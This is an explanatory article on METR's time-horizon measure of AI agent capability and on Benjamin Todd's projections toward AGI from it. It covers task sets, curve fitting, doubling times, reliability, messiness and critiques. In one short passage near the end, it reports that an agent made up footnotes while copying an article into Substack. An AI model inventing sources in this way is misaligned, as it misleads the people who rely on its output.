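# Benjamin Todd on METR's time-horizon trend as a measure of progress toward AGI

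## What METR measured in March 2025

The task-completion time horizon measures AI capability in human working time. An AI agent, a model with tools for carrying out many steps toward a goal, attempts a large set of tasks that skilled people have also been timed doing. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do, introduced the measure on 19 March 2025. It reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

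Benjamin Todd wrote about the result on his Substack the next day. Todd is the founder of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find careers working on large global problems. His post, *The most important graph in AI right now*, used the trend to project when AI might do weeks of work unaided. The reliability of such a projection depends on how METR chose its tasks, timed the people who did them and fitted its curve.

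### The tasks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper behind the release, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out to put models as far apart as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and o1 (2024) on one scale. This is hard with ordinary benchmarks because the questions in each tend to be similarly difficult. Early models fail nearly all of them and later models solve nearly all of them, so researchers have to move to a new benchmark whose scores they cannot compare with the old ones. METR instead combined 170 tasks from three sets, which take people from a second to more than a day of work.

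| Task set | Number of tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds) |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from sample files (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 | 8 hours each | Repair a language model after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the numbers that represent words |

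HCAST covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. METR wrote the SWAA questions for this study because its other tasks were all too long for the models of 2019 to 2022 to solve. A computer program scores every task, and each task is self-contained, so an outsider can do it from the instructions. When the paper appeared later in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, its title had become *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which describes the 170 tasks more accurately.

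### Timing the people

METR used more than 800 timed human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, did the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, with their screens recorded to prevent cheating. On HCAST, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff did the SWAA questions in a web application that could time answers of a second or two.

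The length of an HCAST task is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, rather than the two and a half an ordinary average would give. METR chose this because completion times vary by large multiples, and one very slow worker would otherwise dominate the figure. METR's researchers estimated the length of the 21 HCAST tasks that had no successful times. RE-Bench instead gave everyone eight hours, and a model had to reach the average score of people who spent about that long.

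Leaving out the failed human attempts was debatable, since only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. Kwa and colleagues defended the exclusion by arguing that many people failed for reasons that do not apply to a model, such as boredom or a payment scheme that made it worthwhile to give up early. They conceded that the exclusion biases the lengths of long tasks downward, because the people who finish a hard task tend to be fast. That bias would make the models look slightly worse than they were.

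In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan (2026) raised a deeper objection with Rein, who co-wrote the paper. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may take about the same time for people who know how, but far fewer people can solve the equation, so human time misses part of what makes a task hard. Rein replied that METR wanted to factor expertise out. Many benchmarks already rank problems by how few people can solve them, and models did extremely well on those while still struggling with everyday tasks. He suggested that, with expertise set aside, the time a task takes may track the number of actions it requires, though he called this speculative. Some of the long tasks still require specialist knowledge. In one, the solver has to break a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, and Rein said this task depends more on expertise than on the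 number of steps.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR ran each model about eight times on each task and marked every run as a pass or a failure. Most models used the same simple scaffold, a program that let them issue commands to a computer and see the results. GPT-2 could not process enough text at once to use the scaffold, so METR gave it zero on all the longer tasks. This seems safe because the much stronger GPT-3 also scored zero on them.

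The next step was to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0, to each model's passes and failures. Its horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so that going from one minute to two counts as the same distance as going from one hour to two. If L is the length of a task, the chance of success is

p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^β)

For each model, the fit gives the 50% horizon h, which is the task length L at which the success fraction is 1/2, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Tasks are grouped into families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of several sizes. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n so that large families don't dominate the result.

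The same curve determines the horizon at other success rates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which is h × (1/4)^(1/β) at 80%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was the best that METR had measured in March 2025. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. Because the 80% horizon was almost exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, β must be close to 1. On that curve, the model has a 94% chance of completing a four-minute task, a 20% chance for a four-hour task and an 11% chance for an eight-hour task. If β had been 2 with the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would have been about 30 minutes.

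METR's announcement of the paper, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, says that in the raw results, models at the time succeeded almost every time on tasks that take humans under four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks that take them over about four hours.

### The trend and METR's extrapolation

GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reached roughly five minutes in METR's first estimates, although METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later cut the figures for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. OpenAI's o1 reached 39 minutes at the end of 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour.

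METR drew a straight line through the logarithms of these horizons, plotted against the models' release dates. A straight line on such a plot is exponential growth:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

Here H0 is the horizon at some starting date, t is the time since then and d is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimate d at 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. At the estimated rate, the horizon grows a little more than threefold each year.

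METR was more confident of the trend's slope than of any single model's horizon. If the tasks of a given length happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the slope hardly changes. The choice of years affected the slope more. Models from 2023 to 2025, on the longer tasks alone, gave a doubling time of 191 days, while those from 2024 alone gave one of about three months. METR could not tell whether the faster pace was a real acceleration or noise from a handful of models, so its announcement claimed only that the pace was between one and four doublings a year.

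At 80% success the horizons were roughly five times shorter than at 50%, and they doubled every 213 days, almost exactly the same pace. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the 80% figure is not an independent estimate. As one of the paper's main authors explained in a note for METR (2026), a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit the upper part of the success range separately.

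METR then extended the trend line to a horizon of one month, which it counted as 167 working hours. New employees start to be useful after about a month, and the researchers thought that a system able to do month-long tasks even half the time might transform society. Their worked example starts from o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching 167 hours means increasing that by a factor of about 257, or eight doublings. At 218 days per doubling, slightly slower than the headline figure, this would take 4.8 years from o1's release in December 2024, ending in autumn 2029.

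If o1's true horizon had been half as long, the projected date would be one doubling later, about seven months, whereas a doubling time twice as long would make it 4.8 years later. Allowing for noise in its data, METR gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. A revised version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues added OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, and moved the interval to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Neither interval allows for a future change in the growth rate or for the chance that the tasks are a poor guide to real work, which METR regarded as the larger uncertainties.

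### Two common misreadings

The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a human needs for the task, not the time an AI agent spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its current figures, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look up less. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them up. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The human times are for someone closer to a freelancer or a new hire than to an employee who knows the project.

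A model's horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success, not the longest task it has ever solved. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it in nearly the latter words, a few lines above a correct account of the curve. o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes but solved some tasks that take people more than four hours, and models also fail tasks well below their horizons. METR's page gives the later example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An even chance at a given length therefore partly reflects a mix of tasks the model reliably solves and tasks it reliably fails.

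The horizon also depends on results from tasks of very different lengths. In its 2026 study of modelling assumptions, METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success in the results of a recent model, Claude Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. With no unexpected failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve dropped more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

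### Where Todd's account is looser

Todd briefly conveys the idea of the measurement, and most of his simplifications do little harm. He writes that METR sorted tasks by how long they take humans and found the longest length at which each model completed more than half of them. METR actually fitted one curve to all the tasks together, rather than counting successes within each band of length, as his description suggests. Its 170 tasks ranged from seconds to 30 hours, so it had too few at any one length to do much else. Todd also credits o1 with tasks of "just under an hour", which fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes better than o1's 39.

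Todd's name for the shortest tasks, "computer use tasks", could mislead readers more. In AI research the phrase usually means operating a computer on screen with a mouse and keyboard, but the SWAA questions are multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank. The distinction matters because later work that METR cites found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software tasks.

Todd's most important imprecision is about reliability. He projected that by late 2028 AI would manage multi-week tasks half the time and multi-day tasks with "close to 100% reliability". METR published no time horizons for reliability levels above 80%. By the 2026 note's estimate, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of length, with almost none of them faulty. That is more tasks per band than the whole 2025 collection held. METR's formula does not support Todd's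 claim either. If a future model had a 50% horizon of 167 hours and the same slope as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its 90% horizon would be about 19 hours, or two to three working days, and its 99% horizon would be about 1 hour 40 minutes.

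## Why Todd called it the most important graph, and what he projected from it (March to May 2025)

Todd's argument starts from the point at which AI can do AI research. A company with such a model could run many copies of it as extra researchers, and their work would improve the next model. He thought this might start an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement speeds up the next. If AI could not do this research by about 2030, he expected progress to slow.

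Todd called METR's graph "perhaps the most important single piece of evidence for short timelines", meaning forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who was then finishing a forecast called *AI 2027*, commented on METR's announcement that the graph was probably "the most important single piece of evidence about AGI timelines right now". But Kokotajlo already expected AGI within about three years, and he took the graph as mild evidence for a later date. He recalled feeling slightly relieved by it, and said it was a small part of why he moved his median forecast from 2027 to 2028.

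### The RE-Bench comparison

Todd began with RE-Bench, METR's seven research-engineering tasks, because they come closest to the work AI researchers do. Near the end of 2024, an agent built on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than human experts when both had two hours. Beyond two hours, the agent improved little while the experts kept improving. In *The Case for AGI by 2030*, a longer article that he narrated as a podcast in May 2025, Todd said the experts overtook the agent at about four hours.

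The two hours here are a time limit, not a time horizon. METR put o1's horizon at 39 minutes. Both results can be right because RE-Bench gives credit for partial progress, such as lowering a model's error somewhat, while Kwa and colleagues counted only full passes toward the horizon, so an agent could lead at two hours and still fail the task.

Todd then pointed out that six months earlier, GPT-4o could do only tasks that took people about 30 minutes. That figure came from an older METR evaluation with a different set of tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the two-hour result. The time-horizon graph was better evidence for the trend because it plotted every model on the same scale.

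### Why smart models had not automated jobs

By early 2025, models could answer science and mathematics questions better than many experts, yet companies had automated little knowledge work. Todd's explanation was that most valuable work requires people to work out what needs doing, coordinate with colleagues and keep projects going for days or weeks, rather than complete well-defined tasks lasting an hour. Even putting up a shelf involves choosing a place and a design, hiring someone, agreeing on a price and checking the result.

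If task length was what held AI back, the growth of the time horizon would show when that might change. Todd thought models that could finish multi-week tasks would be like "digital workers", whom a manager could hire by the hundred. With some oversight, they could also take on projects lasting years, such as a PhD thesis, by splitting them into shorter pieces.

The graph supports only part of this explanation. Choosing what to do and coordinating with others are difficult for reasons other than a task's length, and METR's self-contained tasks hardly tested either skill.

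Todd then imagined giving every human AI researcher ten digital engineers able to complete multi-week projects. He guessed that this could more than double the field's productivity, which might be enough to start the feedback loop. The guess is uncertain because researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and the new engineers would have to share it. Still, Kwa and colleagues thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours. If horizons double every seven months, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 becomes 30 hours around January 2028, so any such speed-up could begin before the date of Todd's main projection.

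### The projections

The March post projects that AI will complete half of multi-week tasks by late 2028 and half of multi-month projects two years later. In *The Case for AGI by 2030*, Todd also expected that by the end of 2026, AI would manage tasks that take people six hours if the slower trend held. If the faster trend since 2024 continued, with a doubling every four months, he expected tasks "almost twice as long", or roughly a day.

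The table recalculates each figure from the starting points that Todd's numbers suggest.

| Date | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Todd's projection | Recalculated horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 1 hour, March 2025 | 7 months | Multi-week tasks | 86 hours, or about two working weeks |
| End of 2030 | 1 hour, March 2025 | 7 months | Multi-month projects | About 930 hours, or five and a half working months |
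| End of 2026 | 30 minutes, end of 2024 | 7 months | 6 hours | 5.4 hours |
| End of 2026 | 30 minutes, end of 2024 | 4 months | Almost twice as long, roughly a day | 32 hours, or four working days |

The first three projections hold up. The 2028 figure barely counts as multi-week, and METR's threshold of one working month comes about seven months later, in mid-2029. That is close to METR's central estimate of late 2029.

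The last projection is much too low for the trend it describes. If task length doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years, from 30 minutes to 32 hours, or from o1's measured 39 minutes to about 42 hours. Todd seems to have applied "almost twice" to the length of the tasks instead of the speed of the trend. Doubling the length adds only one doubling, but a trend that runs 1.75 times as fast has 1.75 times as many doublings in the same period.

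His article also projects that AI could do multi-week software tasks in under two years, which fits the faster trend better. On that trend, a 30-minute horizon at the end of 2024 grows to 80 hours by about June 2027, roughly two years after the recording. A one-day horizon at the end of 2026 would have to grow tenfold in five months to reach the same point. Kwa and colleagues calculated something similar from the 2024–2025 trend, with a 50% probability that a one-month horizon would arrive in 2027 or early 2028.

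Todd went further than these numbers in his opening line, writing that the projected trend "appears to get us to 'AGI' by 2028". METR's forecast covered only software tasks. Kwa and colleagues distinguished a one-month horizon on those tasks from a "1-month AGI", which would outperform most knowledgeable people at most tasks when the people had a month to work. They thought a system with a one-month horizon might well have broad abilities too, since AI's performance in different areas had risen together in the past. *The Case for AGI by 2030* is more careful, and says that such systems could satisfy many people's definitions of AGI.

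### What Todd added later

Todd later added two updates to the March post. He wrote the first after METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, saying that the model appeared to be on the faster trend. The online discussion *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* gives early time-horizon figures of about 1.5 hours for o3 and 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released less than two months earlier. The difference between o3 and the long-term trend was statistically significant. One participant guessed that horizons would keep doubling every three to four months on well-defined tasks, where companies could use reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts), and every seven months on more realistic work.

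In the second update, from July 2025, Todd says that METR had since found similar rates of improvement in other domains. He had already noted the faster pace of the previous year in the original post and suggested that the cause was reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* later supported that suggestion. It found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures, including METR's horizon, and that the trend for reasoning models was two to three times as fast as for other models.

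### Why Todd expected the trend to last until 2028

Todd thought the trend would more likely than not continue until 2028, because companies would keep increasing the computing power and research effort behind it. He estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing more than fourfold a year, and that better algorithms made the same computing power about three times as effective each year. Together these gave a twelvefold annual increase in what he called effective compute.

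At that rate, someone would train a model by around 2028 with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, as large an increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Training it might cost $10 billion, which Todd considered affordable for companies with annual profits of $50 billion to $100 billion. He thought a shortage of training text was the most likely obstacle, though he cited Epoch AI's estimate that enough would be available.

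Reasoning models offered another route. A developer can give a model thousands of mathematics problems, check the answers and train it further on the reasoning that led to correct ones. This also produces new training data. Todd put the cost of this stage for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about $1 million, so the leading companies could afford to do a thousand times more of it. Models could also think usefully for longer. He estimated about a minute for GPT-4o and the equivalent of an hour for o1. This thinking time is a different measure from the time horizon.

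The final part of his case was that developers would build better agents. They could improve the software that gives a model its memory and tools, train models to see what is on a screen, and use successful runs as training data. Small gains in reliability can matter a great deal here. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is

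P = p^n

An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing a 20-step task, such as finding and booking a hotel. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. The length of task it has an even chance of completing rises from about seven steps to 69, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows tasks about ten times as long. Under this simple model, halving the error rate every seven months would produce METR's trend.

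Real agents can also recover from mistakes, and Kwa and colleagues found that newer ones were better at it. In a sample of 31 failed runs by GPT-4, 12 failed because the model kept repeating an action that did not work, compared with two of 32 failed runs by o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's, but o1 was failing on harder tasks.

This evidence makes further progress likely, but it doesn't show that the horizon will keep doubling at the same rate. Todd called agents the most uncertain of his drivers. Kwa and colleagues were also less confident about computing power. The amount used to train leading language models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and they did not know whether it could grow by many more factors of ten in the next five years. They expected limits on computing power to slow the trend somewhat, and thought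 training models to act as agents would more likely speed it up, although the gains of 2024 and 2025 might have been a one-time boost.

### Why the curve might bend upward

Todd thought the growth might become faster than exponential. He asked what skills an AI that can do multi-month tasks would lack for multi-year ones. Past some level of reliability, agents might be able to work indefinitely. He suggested the acceleration might already have started in 2024.

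Kwa and colleagues gave a version of this argument that follows from the definition of a time horizon. An AGI that could do every task human experts can do, at a given success rate, would have an infinite horizon because there would be no upper limit on the length of those tasks. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially before such a system arrived.

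The definition alone gives no reason to expect AGI sooner, because the argument begins by assuming that AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo added a reason to do with skills. A ten-day project probably requires few skills that a one-day project doesn't, while the step from six minutes to an hour requires many. If models learn skills at a steady pace, later doublings should come faster. He suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

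T = d + 0.9d + 0.81d + ... = 10d

Counting from March 2025, the limit falls in January 2031 if the first doubling takes seven months, and in July 2028 if it takes four. If each doubling took 20% less time than the last, all the doublings together would take five times as long as the first, and even the seven-month case would reach the limit in February 2028. One of the people who wrote the METR paper replied that the team had left out this kind of forecast because they couldn't tell from the data whether the figure was 10% or 20%. In January 2026 METR still thought there was a good argument that growth would eventually be faster than exponential, but said there was little data on its shape.

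The skills argument is plausible but has gaps. Models may improve gradually at every skill rather than acquire missing skills one by one. Skills for long projects may also take longer to learn because there are fewer examples to train on.

Human completion time is also a less meaningful measure for very long tasks. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but many able mathematicians had tried and failed. METR's method counts only successful attempts, so it would treat the proof as a seven-year task. An AI that failed at half of such tasks might still match the best human experts, so it could count as AGI even with a finite time horizon.

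### Why progress might slow around 2030

Todd expected computing power and research staff to become much harder to increase between 2028 and 2032. Another tenfold increase after the $10 billion training run would require hundreds of billions in investment, and the one after that would require trillions. AI chips might use 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need about 40%. He thought TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could make five times as many, but that making fifty times as many would be a huge challenge. OpenAI's staff had grown from about 300 in 2021 to 3,000, and Todd did not think the field's workforce could keep growing that fast far into the 2030s.

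To show what a slowdown would mean, Todd wrote that if computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew by 50% a year, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. That is about right if 50% is their combined growth rate. If each grows by 50%, as his wording suggests, the leap would take about seven years, almost three times as long as before.

He described the result as a race in which either AI would start earning enough money and doing enough research to sustain its own progress, or progress would slow and humans would remain the bottleneck. He put the odds at roughly 50:50, though his estimate varied between 30% and 80% depending on the day. In his rough sketch, the chance of AGI arriving in any given year rises until about 2027, then falls to perhaps a tenth of its 2025 level by the mid-2030s. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, 80,000 Hours' updated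 version of his article, keeps the argument that these inputs cannot grow at current rates much beyond 2030.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used a doubling time of 170 days and estimated that AI would be able to complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability in about four years. Redwood also expected growth in computing power to start slowing near the end of that period, but thought faster-than-exponential growth was plausible by then.

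The timing makes Todd's forecast sensitive to small changes in the trend. If the doubling time were ten months instead of seven, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would grow to only about 120 hours by the end of 2030. That is less than the working month METR used as its threshold, and Todd expected growth in computing power to be slowing by then.

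## Todd's caveats about benchmark tasks and real work, and the evidence on them

Todd's projections about real work are based on measurements from benchmark tasks. His March 2025 post gave several reasons why progress on such tasks might not carry over to jobs, and METR's paper already had data on some of these reasons.

### Clear success conditions

A benchmark task needs a result that someone can score, which much real work lacks. Todd accepted this but pointed to METR's study of "messiness". Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work harder than benchmarks, and gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for every feature it had. The features include irreversible mistakes, an environment that changes while the agent works, opponents that exploit the agent's weaknesses, and scoring rules that leave it unsure what to aim for.

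The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. With each extra point, the agents' success rate fell about 8 percentage points further below what the task's length predicted.

But AI improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks. For tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier half and the cleaner half. Todd concluded that AI was "still on track to tackle messy tasks", only later. That is a reasonable conclusion for the moderately messy tasks METR had, but the results are much weaker evidence about research. If each point of messiness lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points, a task scoring 12 would have a success rate about 70 points lower than an average task of the same length. The relationship probably stops being linear before a score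 of 12, and METR had no tasks that could be used to find where.

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay for the publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin argued that METR should have led with the messier half of its tasks, on which no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. But messier tasks also tend to be longer, so that figure reflects both messiness and length. The success rate on the shorter messy tasks rose by 40 points, so it must have exceeded 30%, and the longer messy tasks probably account for much of the low overall figure.

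METR may also have overstated the effect of messiness, because it chose features that seemed hard for the models of the time. People can misjudge which features are hard for models. One task was to find a fact in a folder of documents. When METR gave the files meaningless names and removed a report's name from the question, the time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. Given the original question, which mentioned an "AR report", o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing and guessed.

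### Reliability

An even chance of success is too low for many jobs. Todd wrote that progress at higher success rates was similar "but lagged by a couple of years". If the horizon at the higher rate is k times shorter and the doubling time is d, the delay is

delay = d × log₂(k)

METR's 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as its 50% horizons. A fivefold increase takes 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months if each doubling takes seven months and nine months if each takes four. Todd therefore overstated the delay for 80% reliability. On the same fitted curve, a two-year delay corresponds to a success rate of about 90%.

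Some work needs higher reliability than that. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, extended the curve to 99% reliability soon after METR's paper appeared. A model with a 50% horizon of an hour would have a 99% horizon of less than a minute. Closing that hundredfold gap would take nearly four years on the long-term trend. Ho cautioned that such estimates are unreliable, and that METR's human workers had failed about half of the hour-long tasks.

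Todd thought that by 2030, AI might complete half of well-defined month-long tasks but still be unreliable at messier ones that required a lot of background knowledge. Human leaders would then remain "a crucial bottleneck", even with a good deal of automation.

### The choice of tasks

Todd also acknowledged that a different set of tasks could give a different date. AI could do some tasks that take people hours but failed at computer tasks that take them almost no time, so he called a single time horizon "a significant simplification". He thought robotic manipulation and original research insights might be a very long way off. Ho gave an extreme example from the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, in which a similar analysis based on chess would have given early-1990s computers horizons of hours or days.

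METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested how much the result depended on using software tasks. METR fitted the same kind of curve to published scores on nine benchmarks. For some benchmarks, it had only an overall score and had to assume the curve's slope, so the individual estimates are rough.

Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, in which a model works from what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR estimated that visual computer use was about two years behind the other areas. That fits a doubling time of about four months, but with a doubling time of seven months, the same gap would mean a delay of three to four years. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled much more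 slowly, about every 20 months.

Todd's July 2025 update about progress in other domains fits most of these results but leaves out self-driving. The study also covered little of the economy. METR noted that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either.

A time horizon is not a useful measure for some work. Models answered questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1's success rate was not significantly related to the price of the job.

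Visual computer use has improved a lot since then. In 2025 Ho put the best AI score on OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks in METR's study, at 42.5%, compared with about 73% for people. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a later version. The scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the weakness METR found in 2025 was not a lasting barrier.

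### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Todd thought the most important objection might be that reinforcement learning works well for one-hour tasks but stops working at some longer length. To reward successful attempts, a developer has to know which ones succeeded. A program can check a mathematics answer in seconds, but a business strategy may take months to produce results, and people may still disagree about whether it was a good one. Todd added that it is much harder to create a good set of examples of such work for a model's initial training.

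Long tasks cause problems even when a program can check the result. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and cannot recover from mistakes has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, but only about a 0.1% chance of completing a 690-step one. Each attempt at the longer task also takes ten times as long, so each success takes about 5,000 times as long on average.

METR's fitted curve falls more gradually. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope, a model would succeed about 9% of the time on tasks ten times as long as its horizon, so each success would take about 55 times as much compute as one on a task at its horizon. In either case, a single reward at the end gives little information about which steps mattered.

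If developers could not overcome this, Todd expected the trend to level off within a few years. The world would then have "extremely smart AI assistants" but nothing close to autonomous workers, which he considered a pretty good outcome for humanity. He answered the objection by saying that recent AI progress had taught people not to "bet against straight lines on a graph". That is a reason to expect developers to find a solution, but it does not indicate what the solution would be.

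The graph might also miss such a plateau. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, pointed out that developers can train models on any task that a program can grade. Models already receive a lot of this training, so a benchmark made of such tasks tends to overestimate how well they do real work. METR's horizon could therefore keep rising even if progress slowed on work with unclear rewards.

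### From an hour-long horizon to an hour of work

By spring 2025 the best models had horizons of an hour or more, yet people still wrote their own emails, most of which take far less time. Ho attributed this partly to domain and reliability, but he also argued that real tasks depend on information the model lacks. A model could write a polite reply to an email about a possible job, but it lacked information about whether Ho was interested or when he was free. Giving it his calendar would be easy, but giving it what people had told him in person would require recording their conversations, which raises privacy problems.

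Todd expected models to get better at work that needs a lot of context, because they could process increasing amounts of text at once. But a longer input helps only if someone has written the information down. A small experiment by Kwa and colleagues suggests that people work much faster on a project they know well. They gave problems from one of METR's code repositories to outside contractors and three AI models. The code's maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the contractors, and the models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. At those ratios, a one-hour horizon corresponds to between 3 and 12 minutes of a maintainer's work.

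One of these jobs was to add simple comments to ten files. It took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and the models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts. The experiment had only five problems, so the ratio is uncertain.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher gave agents three pieces of his own team's work. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive economic model as a working website, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted a newsletter article, but after about 40 comments the draft still had so many small errors that the researcher would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas copied the text of a finished article into Substack but made up the footnotes.

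The researcher found the article easier than the website, but he expected AI to take longer to master the article, partly because developers cannot easily measure improvements in writing. He gave AI a 50% chance of doing all three jobs by early 2029. These are one person's judgments, based on a few attempts with models that have since been surpassed.

Kwa also warned that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks. Part of the reason is the time it takes to check the work. Suppose a person needs time T to do a task and time c to check an AI's attempt, which succeeds with probability p. If the person has to redo every failed attempt, the expected time is c + (1 − p)T, so delegation saves time only when

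c < pT

METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to assess a submission. Given that review time, a 20-minute job would be worth delegating to an AI with a 50% chance of success, but a five-minute job would not. Kwa thought automation might require a success rate of at least 98% where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

Doubling the horizon would not double automation either. A person might have to step in half as often, but the failures would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Kwa also thought it was unclear what a horizon of months or years would mean, because METR's tasks are self-contained and most human projects of that length involve working with others. This is a problem for Todd's picture of digital workers, because even a three-year horizon would not show whether an AI could do a three-year job alone or would need a manager's feedback. Kwa still stood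 by the long-term trend and its extrapolation to a one-month horizon around 2030.

### Witkin's case against the graph

Witkin wanted people to abandon the graph. By his count, 11 of the 35 HCAST task families he could identify had public solutions, which models might have memorized. Another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. He also argued that METR had only about three human completion times per task, that it found the people mainly through its staff's contacts, and that paying them by the hour rewarded slow work.

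Many readers replied that if all the human times were too long by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. Witkin answered that the error might be larger for long tasks, because specialists could save more time on those. If the hour-long tasks took a specialist six minutes and the shortest tasks were timed correctly, the growth from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would imply a doubling time of nearly ten months instead of seven. The one-month horizon would then arrive around 2033.

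METR's limited evidence suggests the opposite. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so the times for short tasks may be more inflated than those for long ones.

Kwa and colleagues also looked at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, with estimates of how long an engineer who knew the code would need. METR's contractors averaged about 33 minutes on four of the easiest problems, compared with an estimate of about four minutes. On two problems rated at one to four hours, their times were close to the estimates. When METR used the estimates to calculate horizons, the doubling time was only about 70 days. These comparisons concern familiarity with the code more than specialist skill, so they do not fully answer Witkin, but nothing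 in them suggests that better human times would flatten the trend. His point about memorized solutions is harder to dismiss.

### Code that passes tests but not review

SWE-bench Verified also allows a direct test of Todd's concern about clear success conditions, because it uses automatic tests in place of the judgment of each project's maintainers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR adjusted the AI results to allow for this strictness.

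Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under human review than under automatic testing. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others failed to fix the problem or broke other code.

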